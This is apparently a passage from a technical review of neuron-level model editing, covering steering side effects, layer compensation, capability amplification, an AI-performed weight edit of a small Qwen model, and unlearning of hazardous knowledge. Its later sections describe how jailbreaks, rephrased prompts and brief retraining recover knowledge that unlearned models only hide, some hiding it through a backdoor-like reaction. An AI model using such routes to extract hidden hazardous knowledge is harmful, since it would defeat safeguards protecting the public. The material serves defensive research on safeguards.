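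For broader behaviours, the side effects may grow on unfamiliar prompts even when the intended effect does not. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested interventions trained in English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With DiffMean on Gemma 2 2B, answers expressed the target concept more clearly by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the new languages. But the loss in relevance to the question rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the new languages, and the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance suffered more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods shown, including prompting.

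Long outputs are worth testing because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. They can also show that an edit is less effective than it first appears. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself partway through an answer after steering has pulled it off topic. A test that stops after the first sentence would count that edit as successful.

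### When later layers compensate

An edit can fail some of these tests even if the researchers found the right neurons. One reason is that other parts of the model may make up for what an ablation removes.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect* with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer's attention or MLP block at a time. For each block, they measured its direct effect on the score of the model's top answer, holding everything else fixed, and the total effect of removing it, letting later layers change in response. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large if later layers depended on the ablated block. In one example, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Some later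 MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. Around the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a block that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Their model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the effect could not have come from training with missing units.

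More recent work suggests that much of this compensation is present before anything goes missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. The researchers weakened these core neurons' signal in steps and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. For most units, the contribution followed a straight line:

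contribution = a + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core's signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Take a unit with an a of 1 and a γ of −3. It contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict, and +1 when the signal is gone. It seems to come to the rescue, but it is only responding to the core as it always does. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these had a negative γ.

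It is still unclear whether this accounts for all compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed attention heads from Pythia-410M one by one and found that existing opposition eased and backup heads did more work. Cutting only the direct connection to the backup heads did not reproduce their increased work, so the cause seems to be more indirect.

Later layers may also undo part of an amplification. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added, even in ordinary use. The reversal grows with the size of the earlier layer's contribution. They suggest this is one reason steering needs such extreme strengths.

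A weak ablation effect does not prove that a neuron is unimportant. Ablating a whole group of neurons and measuring both direct and total effects gives more reliable evidence.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The other reason is that the place where a model stores information need not be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, output correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds noise to the representation of the fact's subject so that the model no longer outputs the right answer, then restores the original internal values in one place at a time. If the answer comes back, that place carried information about the fact. They then used an editing method called ROME to write a false answer into the MLP of one layer at a time, testing nine layers in all.

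Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods, and tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them, tracing still never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do.

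Wang and Veitch (2025) extended the result to random controls in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They replicated an experiment that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The selected heads did far better than random ones with the original, simple edit. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each as effective on their own.

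A control for an optimised edit therefore needs to be optimised in the same way. For CANS, that would mean calculating new coefficients for the random neurons instead of reusing the old ones. The result also suggests that location matters more for simple scaling than for optimised edits, because an optimised edit can write new information into the residual stream from almost anywhere, while scaling can only change what a neuron already contributes.

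Locating the relevant layers before editing sometimes helps. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that generate text by filling in blanks. The correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that editing the MLP layers it had located was important for making models forget particular people selectively. Nobody can yet tell in advance whether locating layers will help, so it is safer to try several locations and compare the results.

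### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Even a selective edit is of limited practical use if a sentence in the prompt works better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the first large comparison. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work 500 different concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. For each concept, the models wrote answers of up to 128 tokens to ten requests, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the test. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

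score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three reduces the score to zero. Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA (a common form of light fine-tuning) 0.615, DiffMean 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165.

Later methods changed the ranking. These are scores on the same benchmark, with one layer steered in each model:

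| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | – |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Autoencoder features, original selection | 0.177 | 0.191 | – |
| Autoencoder features, selected by output | – | 0.546 | – |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Autoencoder features had done badly partly because of how researchers chose them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled their score by choosing features for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose features and came close to matching LoRA, though not prompting. RePS, introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), trains a steering vector on pairs of answers with and without the concept. PrOSV (Bao and colleagues)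 applies a trained vector to only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and beats prompting on two of the three models.

The *AxBench* score covers only two kinds of side effect, losses of relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, maths, bias and jailbreaks. One recent method, A-PSR, beat prompting on the *AxBench* score, but no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without causing more side effects. The comparison gives all eleven measures equal weight, which may not suit every use.

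*AxBench* did not test the scaling of individual neurons, so its rankings are not direct evidence of how well neuron edits would perform. But they do show that outperforming an unmodified model or another steering method is too low a standard. Prompting is a weaker baseline when an edit is meant to suppress something and the user wants to undo it. The RePS researchers found that jailbreak prompts could override an instruction to avoid a concept, while their steering vectors resisted such attacks. Fine-tuning is the more demanding comparison for such edits.

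## Strengthening a capability without retraining

Prompting and fine-tuning are the usual ways to make a model better at something. Several groups have instead tried finding the neurons or weights behind a skill and amplifying them. They assume that the model already has the skill but uses it too weakly to change its answers.

Suppose a model gets a sum wrong because it gives the right answer a score of 5.0 and a wrong answer 5.4. A group of arithmetic neurons contributes 2.0 to the right answer's score and nothing to the wrong one's. Scaling the group by a coefficient of 1.3 raises its contribution to 2.6 and the right answer's score to 5.6, so the model gets the sum right (ignoring any effects on later layers). If the group contributed only 0.1, the coefficient would have to be above 5. If it contributed nothing, no coefficient would help, because amplification cannot add a skill that the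 model lacks.

A test score can rise even if the assumption is wrong, because the edit may have removed something that kept the model from using its skill, such as a tendency never to finish an answer. Removing such an obstacle is useful, but changing the prompt or settings might do it more easily, and once the obstacle is gone, this kind of edit can't improve the model further. Two comparisons help to distinguish the cases. An edit that strengthens maths should improve maths more than unrelated abilities, and the edited model should beat the unedited one when each runs at its best settings.

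### Deleting and scaling maths weights

MathNeuro, which Christ and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, selects weights that matter for maths problems but not for general text. They tested it on Phi 1.5, a model with about a billion parameters and no chat training, and on the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured maths performance on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They checked for side effects with MMLU and RACE, a reading-comprehension test. For comparison, they also selected weights with Wanda, which doesn't exclude those that matter for general text, neurons with LAPE, and the same number of weights at random.

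Setting the selected weights to zero nearly eliminated the models' ability to do maths. In Llama 3.2 1B, this meant zeroing only 1.5–1.8% of the weights, spread fairly evenly across the layers. Scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as they did when the researchers deleted random weights. The models also did worse on three maths tests that had not been used to select the weights, while common-sense reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text were mostly preserved. LAPE gave inconsistent results across models.

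The tests leave some doubt about what the edit removed. GSM8K requires several steps of written working, while MMLU and RACE do not. In the sample answers from Llama 3.2 1B, only the one to a GSM8K question became incoherent, so the deletion might have damaged the ability to write long answers of any kind. However, the models also lost their ability on MathQA, one of the three new maths tests, even though it is multiple-choice. This counts against the explanation, but a non-mathematical puzzle with written working would have tested it directly.

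To strengthen maths, Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by a number slightly above 1. On GSM8K, 1.1 worked best for the four smaller models and 1.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH, the best values for the smaller models were lower, between 1.025 and 1.05. The researchers report improvements of 4–17% on GSM8K and 5–35% on MATH. These percentages are relative to each model's starting score, so a rise from 10% to 13.5% on MATH would count as a 35% improvement. The absolute gain on GSM8K was 3 to 6 percentage points, which means that a model that improved by 4% must have started at about 75% or higher, and one that improved by 17% must have started between about 18% and 35%.

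These gains are hard to measure precisely. The researchers tested GSM8K on 200 questions, so a gain of 3 to 6 points is 6 to 12 more correct answers. They repeated each experiment five times with different examples for selecting the weights, but the same 200 test questions. They also reported the best of eight settings for how many top-ranked weights to consider. They apparently chose both this number and the multiplier using results on test questions, which favours settings that happened to do well on those questions. However, every multiplier they tried raised the GSM8K scores, so the improvement does not depend on one particular value.

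Scaling random weights also helped some of the models, though not consistently. No method lowered MMLU or RACE scores when it scaled its weights, not even Wanda, although deleting the weights Wanda selects wrecks the model's general abilities. The multipliers were probably too small to make a measurable difference on these general tests, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence that MathNeuro's scaling affects only maths.

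Using only one maths problem and one general question to select what to scale also works, though the gains were similar or somewhat smaller than with more data. Deleting what was selected from so little data still harmed other abilities less than Wanda did.

The deletion results are good evidence that the models need these weights for maths, but they do not show that the models underuse them, since weights can be essential and already work as well as they can. The small gains from scaling do not settle whether the weights are underused. Initial experiments suggested that multipliers above 1.1 were too large, which is surprising if underuse was the only problem. A gain of a few points could also come from fewer mistakes in copying numbers or laying out the answer. These results also do not show what scaling whole neurons would do, since MathNeuro edits individual weights.

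### Large gains on small probabilities

Akhtar and colleagues make the strongest claims for amplification. Their method, Selective Neuron Amplification, multiplies the activations of the neurons that respond more to a task than to neutral text. They tried it on twelve tasks, covering arithmetic, poetry, code and logic at three levels of difficulty each. For each task they tested all 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons, and twelve multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4, for a total of 2,016 configurations per task and 24,192 in all.

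Akhtar and colleagues' main finding is that amplification helps most when the model initially gives the correct next token a low probability. In the five tasks where that probability was below 0.07, it rose by 27.85% on average and by 70.3% in the best case. In the seven tasks where it was above 0.10, it rarely rose by more than 7%. The rank correlation between starting probability and gain was −0.762. They conclude that GPT-2 has circuits for arithmetic that are not active enough, and that its circuits for code are already saturated.

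Despite the 24,192 configurations, the correlation is based on 12 data points, one for each task. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.918 to −0.351. An ordinary correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, was weaker (−0.503) and not statistically significant.

The gains are also relative. For the arithmetic tasks, the right token started with a probability between 0.003 and 0.026. A gain of 70% on a probability of 0.02 gives

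0.02 × 1.70 = 0.034

so the model still puts 96.6% of its probability on other tokens. In a preliminary test on another small model, Pythia-160M, the average gain on arithmetic was 178.98%, but the highest starting probability was 0.0032, and a gain of that size would raise it to only 0.009. A 7% gain on a code task that starts at 0.40 adds 0.028, twice as much as the 70% gain on 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues measured how probable the right token was, not how often GPT-2 got a sum right, and a model that always picks the likeliest token might not get a single extra sum right.

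Some negative correlation would appear even if every task responded equally well. Suppose that an edit multiplies the odds of the right token by 1.7 whatever the task:

| Starting probability | New probability | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 68% | 0.014 |
| 0.40 | 0.531 | 33% | 0.131 |
| 0.90 | 0.939 | 4% | 0.039 |

The relative gain shrinks as the starting probability rises because there is less room above it. This doesn't fully explain the results for code tasks, which started at 0.32 to 0.51 and gained 3.2% on average, much less than expected from the table. Amplification does seem to have had a weaker effect on them. But a low starting probability is a poor sign of hidden ability, since even a small increase looks large relative to it.

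Akhtar and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. This matters because the 70.3% is the best result from thousands of configurations, and random groups of neurons searched just as thoroughly might also produce some large relative gains.

Amplifying arithmetic neurons lowered poetry performance by 8 to 12 points, but amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. The researchers' explanation is that the arithmetic edit, in layer 8, affected all the later layers, including the ones that matter for poetry, whereas the model has done its arithmetic before layer 21. If so, edits in late layers should generally disturb fewer other abilities.

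Akhtar and colleagues' last experiment measured accuracy instead of probability. GPT-2 Medium had to label 200 film-review sentences as positive or negative. On the 66 sentences where it was least certain, it was right 34.8% of the time, worse than guessing. Amplifying sentiment neurons in layer 21 raised this by as much as 59.1 points, from 23 correct answers to 62, with the peak at about 12 times amplification. Ten of the neurons were tied to positive sentiment and ten to negative. The researchers do not explain how they chose which group to amplify for each sentence, when the label was what the model was supposed to predict. If the choice depended on the correct label, the edit gave the model the answer. Otherwise, the low starting accuracy suggests that the model was biased towards one label, and correcting that bias would raise accuracy without improving the model's reading of reviews.

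### Choosing a language is not the same as knowing it

Amplifying neurons linked to particular languages more readily produces a visible effect. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying language neurons steered output towards nearly all of the 18 languages they studied. In tests of common-sense reasoning, factual knowledge and translation, amplifying a language's own neurons sometimes improved results in that language, but amplifying another language's neurons generally made them worse.

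The contrast makes sense if these neurons mainly affect which language the model writes in. Amplifying them would then help a model that can answer an Indonesian question but tends to reply in English, but not one that lacks the necessary vocabulary or facts. Where amplification did help, it may therefore have made the model more likely to reply in the right language, although the task scores alone cannot distinguish this from a better command of the language.

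### Neurons that get in the way

Most methods look only for neurons that help with a task. Li and colleagues (2026) also look for neurons that hinder it. They call the two kinds good and bad neurons, and either kind can decide the answer. In the sum at the start of this section, the wrong answer scored 5.4 and the right answer 5.0. Suppose that 0.6 of the wrong answer's score came from a bad neuron. Suppressing that neuron completely would lower the score to 4.8, and the model would get the sum right even though its arithmetic neurons had not changed.

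Bad neurons may have nothing to do with the subject being tested. In a multiple-choice test, a neuron that pushes the model towards option C whatever the question would lower the score in every subject, and suppressing it would raise them all. An experiment that amplifies the good neurons and suppresses the bad ones at the same time doesn't show which change raised the score. Testing the two changes separately, and on another subject, would show whether the edit strengthened the skill or only removed interference with it.

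### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

The best-known case of such an edit dates from November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at maths. Astra could inspect the weights and run code, but could not train the model with gradients. It found a fault that made Qwen repeat itself endlessly while reasoning, and corrected it by changing 0.016% of the weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results, which come from runs with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer:

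| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last two rows suggest that the model improved at least partly because fewer of its answers ran into the limit. Instruction following improved threefold, though it has little to do with mathematics. On MATH-500, the model got about two more problems right for every three answers that no longer ran into the limit.

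### How the edit works

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that kept returning to the same points. It ran the texts through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u, the direction in which the residual stream moves when the model repeats itself.

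Astra then changed the output vectors of neurons in layers 15 and 19 by the rule

new v = v − α (u · v) u

where v is a neuron's output vector and u · v is how far it points along the loop direction. Take the neuron from the first section with the output vector (0.5, −0.2), and suppose that u is (1, 0). With α at 1, the new vector is (0, −0.2), so the neuron no longer affects looping but otherwise works as before. With α at 6, it is (−2.5, −0.2), and with an activation of 3 the neuron now pushes the model strongly away from looping. Multiplying the whole neuron by 0 would also have removed the −0.2, which may do something useful.

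The sign of the activation matters here too, because at an activation of −3 the edited neuron would push the model towards looping. Astra's final edit therefore depends on which neurons it changes. In each of the two layers, it changes the 64 neurons that contributed most to the loop direction on looping text. Each output vector in this model has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

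Astra settled on these values by trial and error, testing each version on a new batch of maths problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| All neurons, random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The comparison with a random direction shows that the choice of direction matters. Selective Neuron Amplification had no such control. Because the batches differed, the smaller gaps in the table could be partly due to chance.

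Finding the direction took 15 minutes, and choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours. Barry replaced those eight hours with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all linear. Each neuron j gets a number cⱼ, which says how much of u to add to its output vector. At any token, the edit then adds the following multiple of u to the residual stream:

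push = Σ cⱼ × activationⱼ

The program minimises Σ |cⱼ| while making the push strongly negative on tokens inside a loop and nearly zero on tokens of productive reasoning. No solution meets these conditions at every token, so each violation adds a penalty to the objective. Minimising Σ |cⱼ| sets most of the cⱼ to zero, so it also determines which neurons to use.

Barry kept only eight neurons in each layer, sixteen in total. The resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests and 7.0% for the original model. These few neurons were thus enough to control the model's looping, which is a matter of repetition rather than mathematical ability.

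### What happened when the loops were not a problem

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge in their post that fixing the loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". Two kinds of evidence support this claim.

One is that the unedited model does about as well as the edited one if it never enters the mode that causes loops. Qwen3.5-0.8B can write out long reasoning before it answers, but this "thinking" mode is off by default, and its makers warn that the model is prone to loops when it is on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test with thinking off and the same token limit. The unedited model scored 44.0–51.7%, depending on how the tester counted answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. A separate replication by Jonathan Coletti tried all four combinations on MATH-500:

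| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With thinking off, the edit lowered the score by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −4.3 to −0.1). Coletti also found that scores fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. An edit that strengthened mathematics should have helped whether thinking was on or off.

In the table, the edited model is still slightly ahead when each version runs in its better mode, by 50.2% to 45.8%. Long reasoning may add a few points once the model can finish it, but the edit would still be removing an obstacle. The comparison is also not quite fair to the original model in thinking mode. According to Novaknown, the model's makers recommend a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition maths and a higher temperature (more randomness in choosing each word) than the researchers used.

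The other evidence comes from Google's Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops. Astra's best edit to this model raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain Astra described as "not established". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, likewise argues that Qwen was never simply bad at mathematics.

### A gradient baseline

Astra had to work without gradients, so its result does not show whether ordinary training would have fixed the loops more easily. Syed (2026) makes that comparison in *A Bias in Disguise*. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 problems. Syed fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers as training data. Accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% after two to nine minutes of training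 on one GPU. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%.

Which edit is better depends on how long the model may reason. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 45.6%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's raised the score to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens.

That is well above what the unedited model achieved with thinking off, so the two edits together improved its performance more than a change of mode did. It is less clear whether they strengthened its mathematics. The form of the change makes it less likely that Syed's training taught the model something about solving problems. The largest gradients fell on a few numbers in the first three layers that hardly vary from token to token, and an edit confined to them acts like a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the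 unedited model worked just as well. Three fixed vectors cannot encode much mathematics, but they could easily change how the model approaches a problem, including when it stops.

### Astra's edit as steering

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, similarly show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra's own edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. The edit always pushes along the loop direction, but how hard it pushes depends on the edited neurons' activations and so varies with the text.

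This description also led to a more effective edit. Astra's rule fixes each neuron's contribution to the push according to how far its output vector already pointed along u. Wang and colleagues kept the same direction but trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength of the push at each token.

They credit Astra with one good decision, computing the loop direction from short invented texts instead of Qwen's real output. This worked substantially better in their tests. Barry's results also support the decision, though less strongly. The model scored 47.8% on MATH-500 with a direction taken from its own traces and 51.7% with Astra's. A plausible reason is that each invented pair contains the same reasoning with and without repetition, whereas real loops also differ from productive reasoning in topic, length and position in the answer.

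## Removing a capability, after training or by design

Deleting a small share of a model's weights nearly eliminated its ability to do maths, while amplifying the same weights raised its maths score by only a few points. So far, such edits remove abilities more reliably than they strengthen them. Removal also matters more for safety, because some of the knowledge in a language model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer system.

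Developers currently train models to refuse harmful requests and use other models to screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that these safeguards leave the knowledge inside the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it with a jailbreak. The case for removing the knowledge is that a jailbreak can't draw out what the model doesn't know. This case is strongest for open models, since anyone who holds the weights can skip the screening and train the refusals away.

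### Gone or only hidden

A low test score does not show that a model has lost knowledge. The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 3,668 four-option questions. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) explains that WMDP comes with collections of biology and cybersecurity text, some for the model to forget and some for it to keep. A model that scores 25% on WMDP is doing no better than guessing. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but fail to use it when it chooses an answer.

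One way to check whether a model has lost information is to change how it is questioned. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten specific information on standard tests, but not when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Although that is the highest rate, not a typical one, a method that fails this badly even some of the time has not removed much.

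The relearning test is stricter. It briefly retrains the model on some of the forgotten material and measures how quickly its old performance returns. Any model can learn a subject from scratch, so this speed means little without a comparison, ideally with a model that never saw the material. If the edited model relearns much faster, it still contained some of the knowledge.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger found another way to tell whether retraining recovers forgotten knowledge or teaches it again. They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Suppose a model originally knew 40 of the 50 facts in the test group. If it gets most of them right again after retraining on unrelated facts, it cannot have learned them from the retraining. Accuracy recovered to as much as 88% of its original level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*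 (2026), a Chinese news report on more recent unlearning research. In the example, that would be about 35 facts.

### Deleting neurons from a trained model

Selective pruning is one of the simplest ways to remove a capability from a finished model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, scored each neuron by comparing its activity on two kinds of text:

score = activity on text to forget / activity on text to keep

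They then deleted the neurons with the highest scores. As with MathNeuro, the second kind of text protects neurons that the model uses for everything. In this invented example, activity is the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign:

| Neuron | Text to forget | Text to keep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The method deletes A first because B, although the most active of the three on the text to forget, is just as active on everything else. The method needs only two batches of text, with no gradients or retraining.

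The approach worked to the extent that neurons were specialised. Pochinkov and Schoots found that some neurons, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, matter much more for one task than for others. But like any score based on activity, this one doesn't show whether a neuron affects the answer. It can also miss neurons that store the knowledge but are equally active on other tasks.

A more serious problem is that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly, a finding by Lo and colleagues that *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites. Cloud and colleagues suspect that it is very hard to identify exactly the right part of a network after training. That would make sense if facts are usually spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found. Deleting the most specialised neurons leaves the others, which may need only a little retraining to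 make up for the loss.

Later work has tried to make removal after training more precise. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that how well removal lasts depends strongly on how the researchers located the components they retrained. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts such as guns or Harry Potter directly from the weights, and reports better robustness than earlier methods. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, think that part of the problem lies outside the neurons. Most methods ignore the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers in the residual stream. If that table still holds some knowledge of a subject, editing the later layers would leave that knowledge in place. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be added to other methods.

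### What neurons revealed about unlearned models

Most current unlearning methods train the model further, penalising it for retaining the targeted knowledge, rather than deleting neurons. Researchers have released many models trained this way. In the second of their two posts, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in public models that had supposedly unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP with the same neuron in the original model. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

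Part of the evidence, according to 凤凰网, comes from scoring a multiple-choice test in a different way. In the usual format, where the model picks one of four lettered answers, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. On most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability.

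The other nine may still have the knowledge. Comparing the neurons showed that the methods hide it in two main ways, one of which would also affect this test. With that one, the unlearned model behaves as if it had a backdoor, meaning a hidden reaction to a particular sort of input. Text about cybersecurity triggers the reaction, which disrupts the model's calculations from then on, so the model ranks answers badly whether or not it still has the knowledge. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way.

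In the other kind, the calculation seems to run more or less normally until the right answer begins to emerge in the later layers, and then the last stages suppress it.

Comparing the models neuron by neuron shows what training changed and on which texts, which a test score can't show. Training had mostly changed mechanisms that interfere with the neurons contributing to the right answers. If it had removed the knowledge, those neurons themselves should have changed. The study covers one subject and a particular collection of public models, so it doesn't prove that knowledge can't be removed after training, but it does show that a low WMDP score is almost no evidence that a method has removed it.

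Hiding knowledge still makes casual misuse harder, and a user who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model to recover it. But the Microsoft results suggest that prompts alone are sometimes enough.

### Deciding where a model learns something

If knowledge is hard to find after training, developers can try to decide in advance where the model will store it. Cloud and colleagues call their method for this gradient routing. A network learns only through gradients, so if no gradient reaches a weight when the model trains on a certain text, that weight can't store anything from that text.

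The procedure has five steps:

1. Reserve some units, such as a group of neurons in several layers, for the capability to be removed.
2. Label some of the training data that teaches this capability.
3. Run the model on each text in the normal way, with every unit taking part.
4. On the labelled data, multiply the gradients by a mask that is 1 for the reserved units and 0 for the others in those layers, then update the weights.
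5. After training, ablate the reserved units.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, only the third is reserved, and the gradients for their activations on a labelled text are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the mask (0, 0, 1) gives 0, 0 and 0.5, which are the gradients that continue backwards. Training on this text changes the weights that determine when the third neuron is active, but not those of the other two. On unlabelled text the mask is (1, 1, 1), so training proceeds as usual.

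Data filtering deletes the labelled data before training. With perfect labels it is the most reliable method, since the model is never trained on the dangerous material. But labels are rarely perfect, and the model still learns from the examples that filtering misses. Gradient routing can partly deal with these examples through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples makes the reserved neurons good at predicting that kind of text. When an unlabelled example of the same kind appears, these neurons are already active and predict much of it correctly. That leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from, so the new knowledge tends to collect in the reserved neurons as well.

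In one of their experiments, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which had been routed. This spread helps if the goal is to remove a whole subject using a few labels, but the reserved part of the model may also collect knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

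### Forests and viruses

For their main test on language models, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model of 28 million parameters on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens from the labelled forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons at the end. A few steps of training on other stories then repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

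The researchers varied the share of forest stories that had labels and compared gradient routing with data filtering and with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forbidden text. They also tested relearning with 64 forest stories. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after relearning. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. Relearning undid most of RMU's effect, but gradient routing did no better than RMU after correcting for the general damage gradient routing had caused.

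The main drawback was that the model became worse at predicting ordinary stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

A comparison method helps to explain why absorption works. It uses separate sets of neurons for forest stories and other stories, with only one set active at a time. With incomplete labels, this method did not remove the ability at all. It treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary stories and switched off the forest neurons, so the neurons for ordinary stories learned about forests instead. Absorption apparently requires the reserved neurons to be active on unlabelled text too.

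The researchers then tried a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, and a more realistic target. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The figures below are increases in loss compared with the model before ablation:

| Text | After ablation | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Biology text from WMDP | +1.687 | +0.182 |
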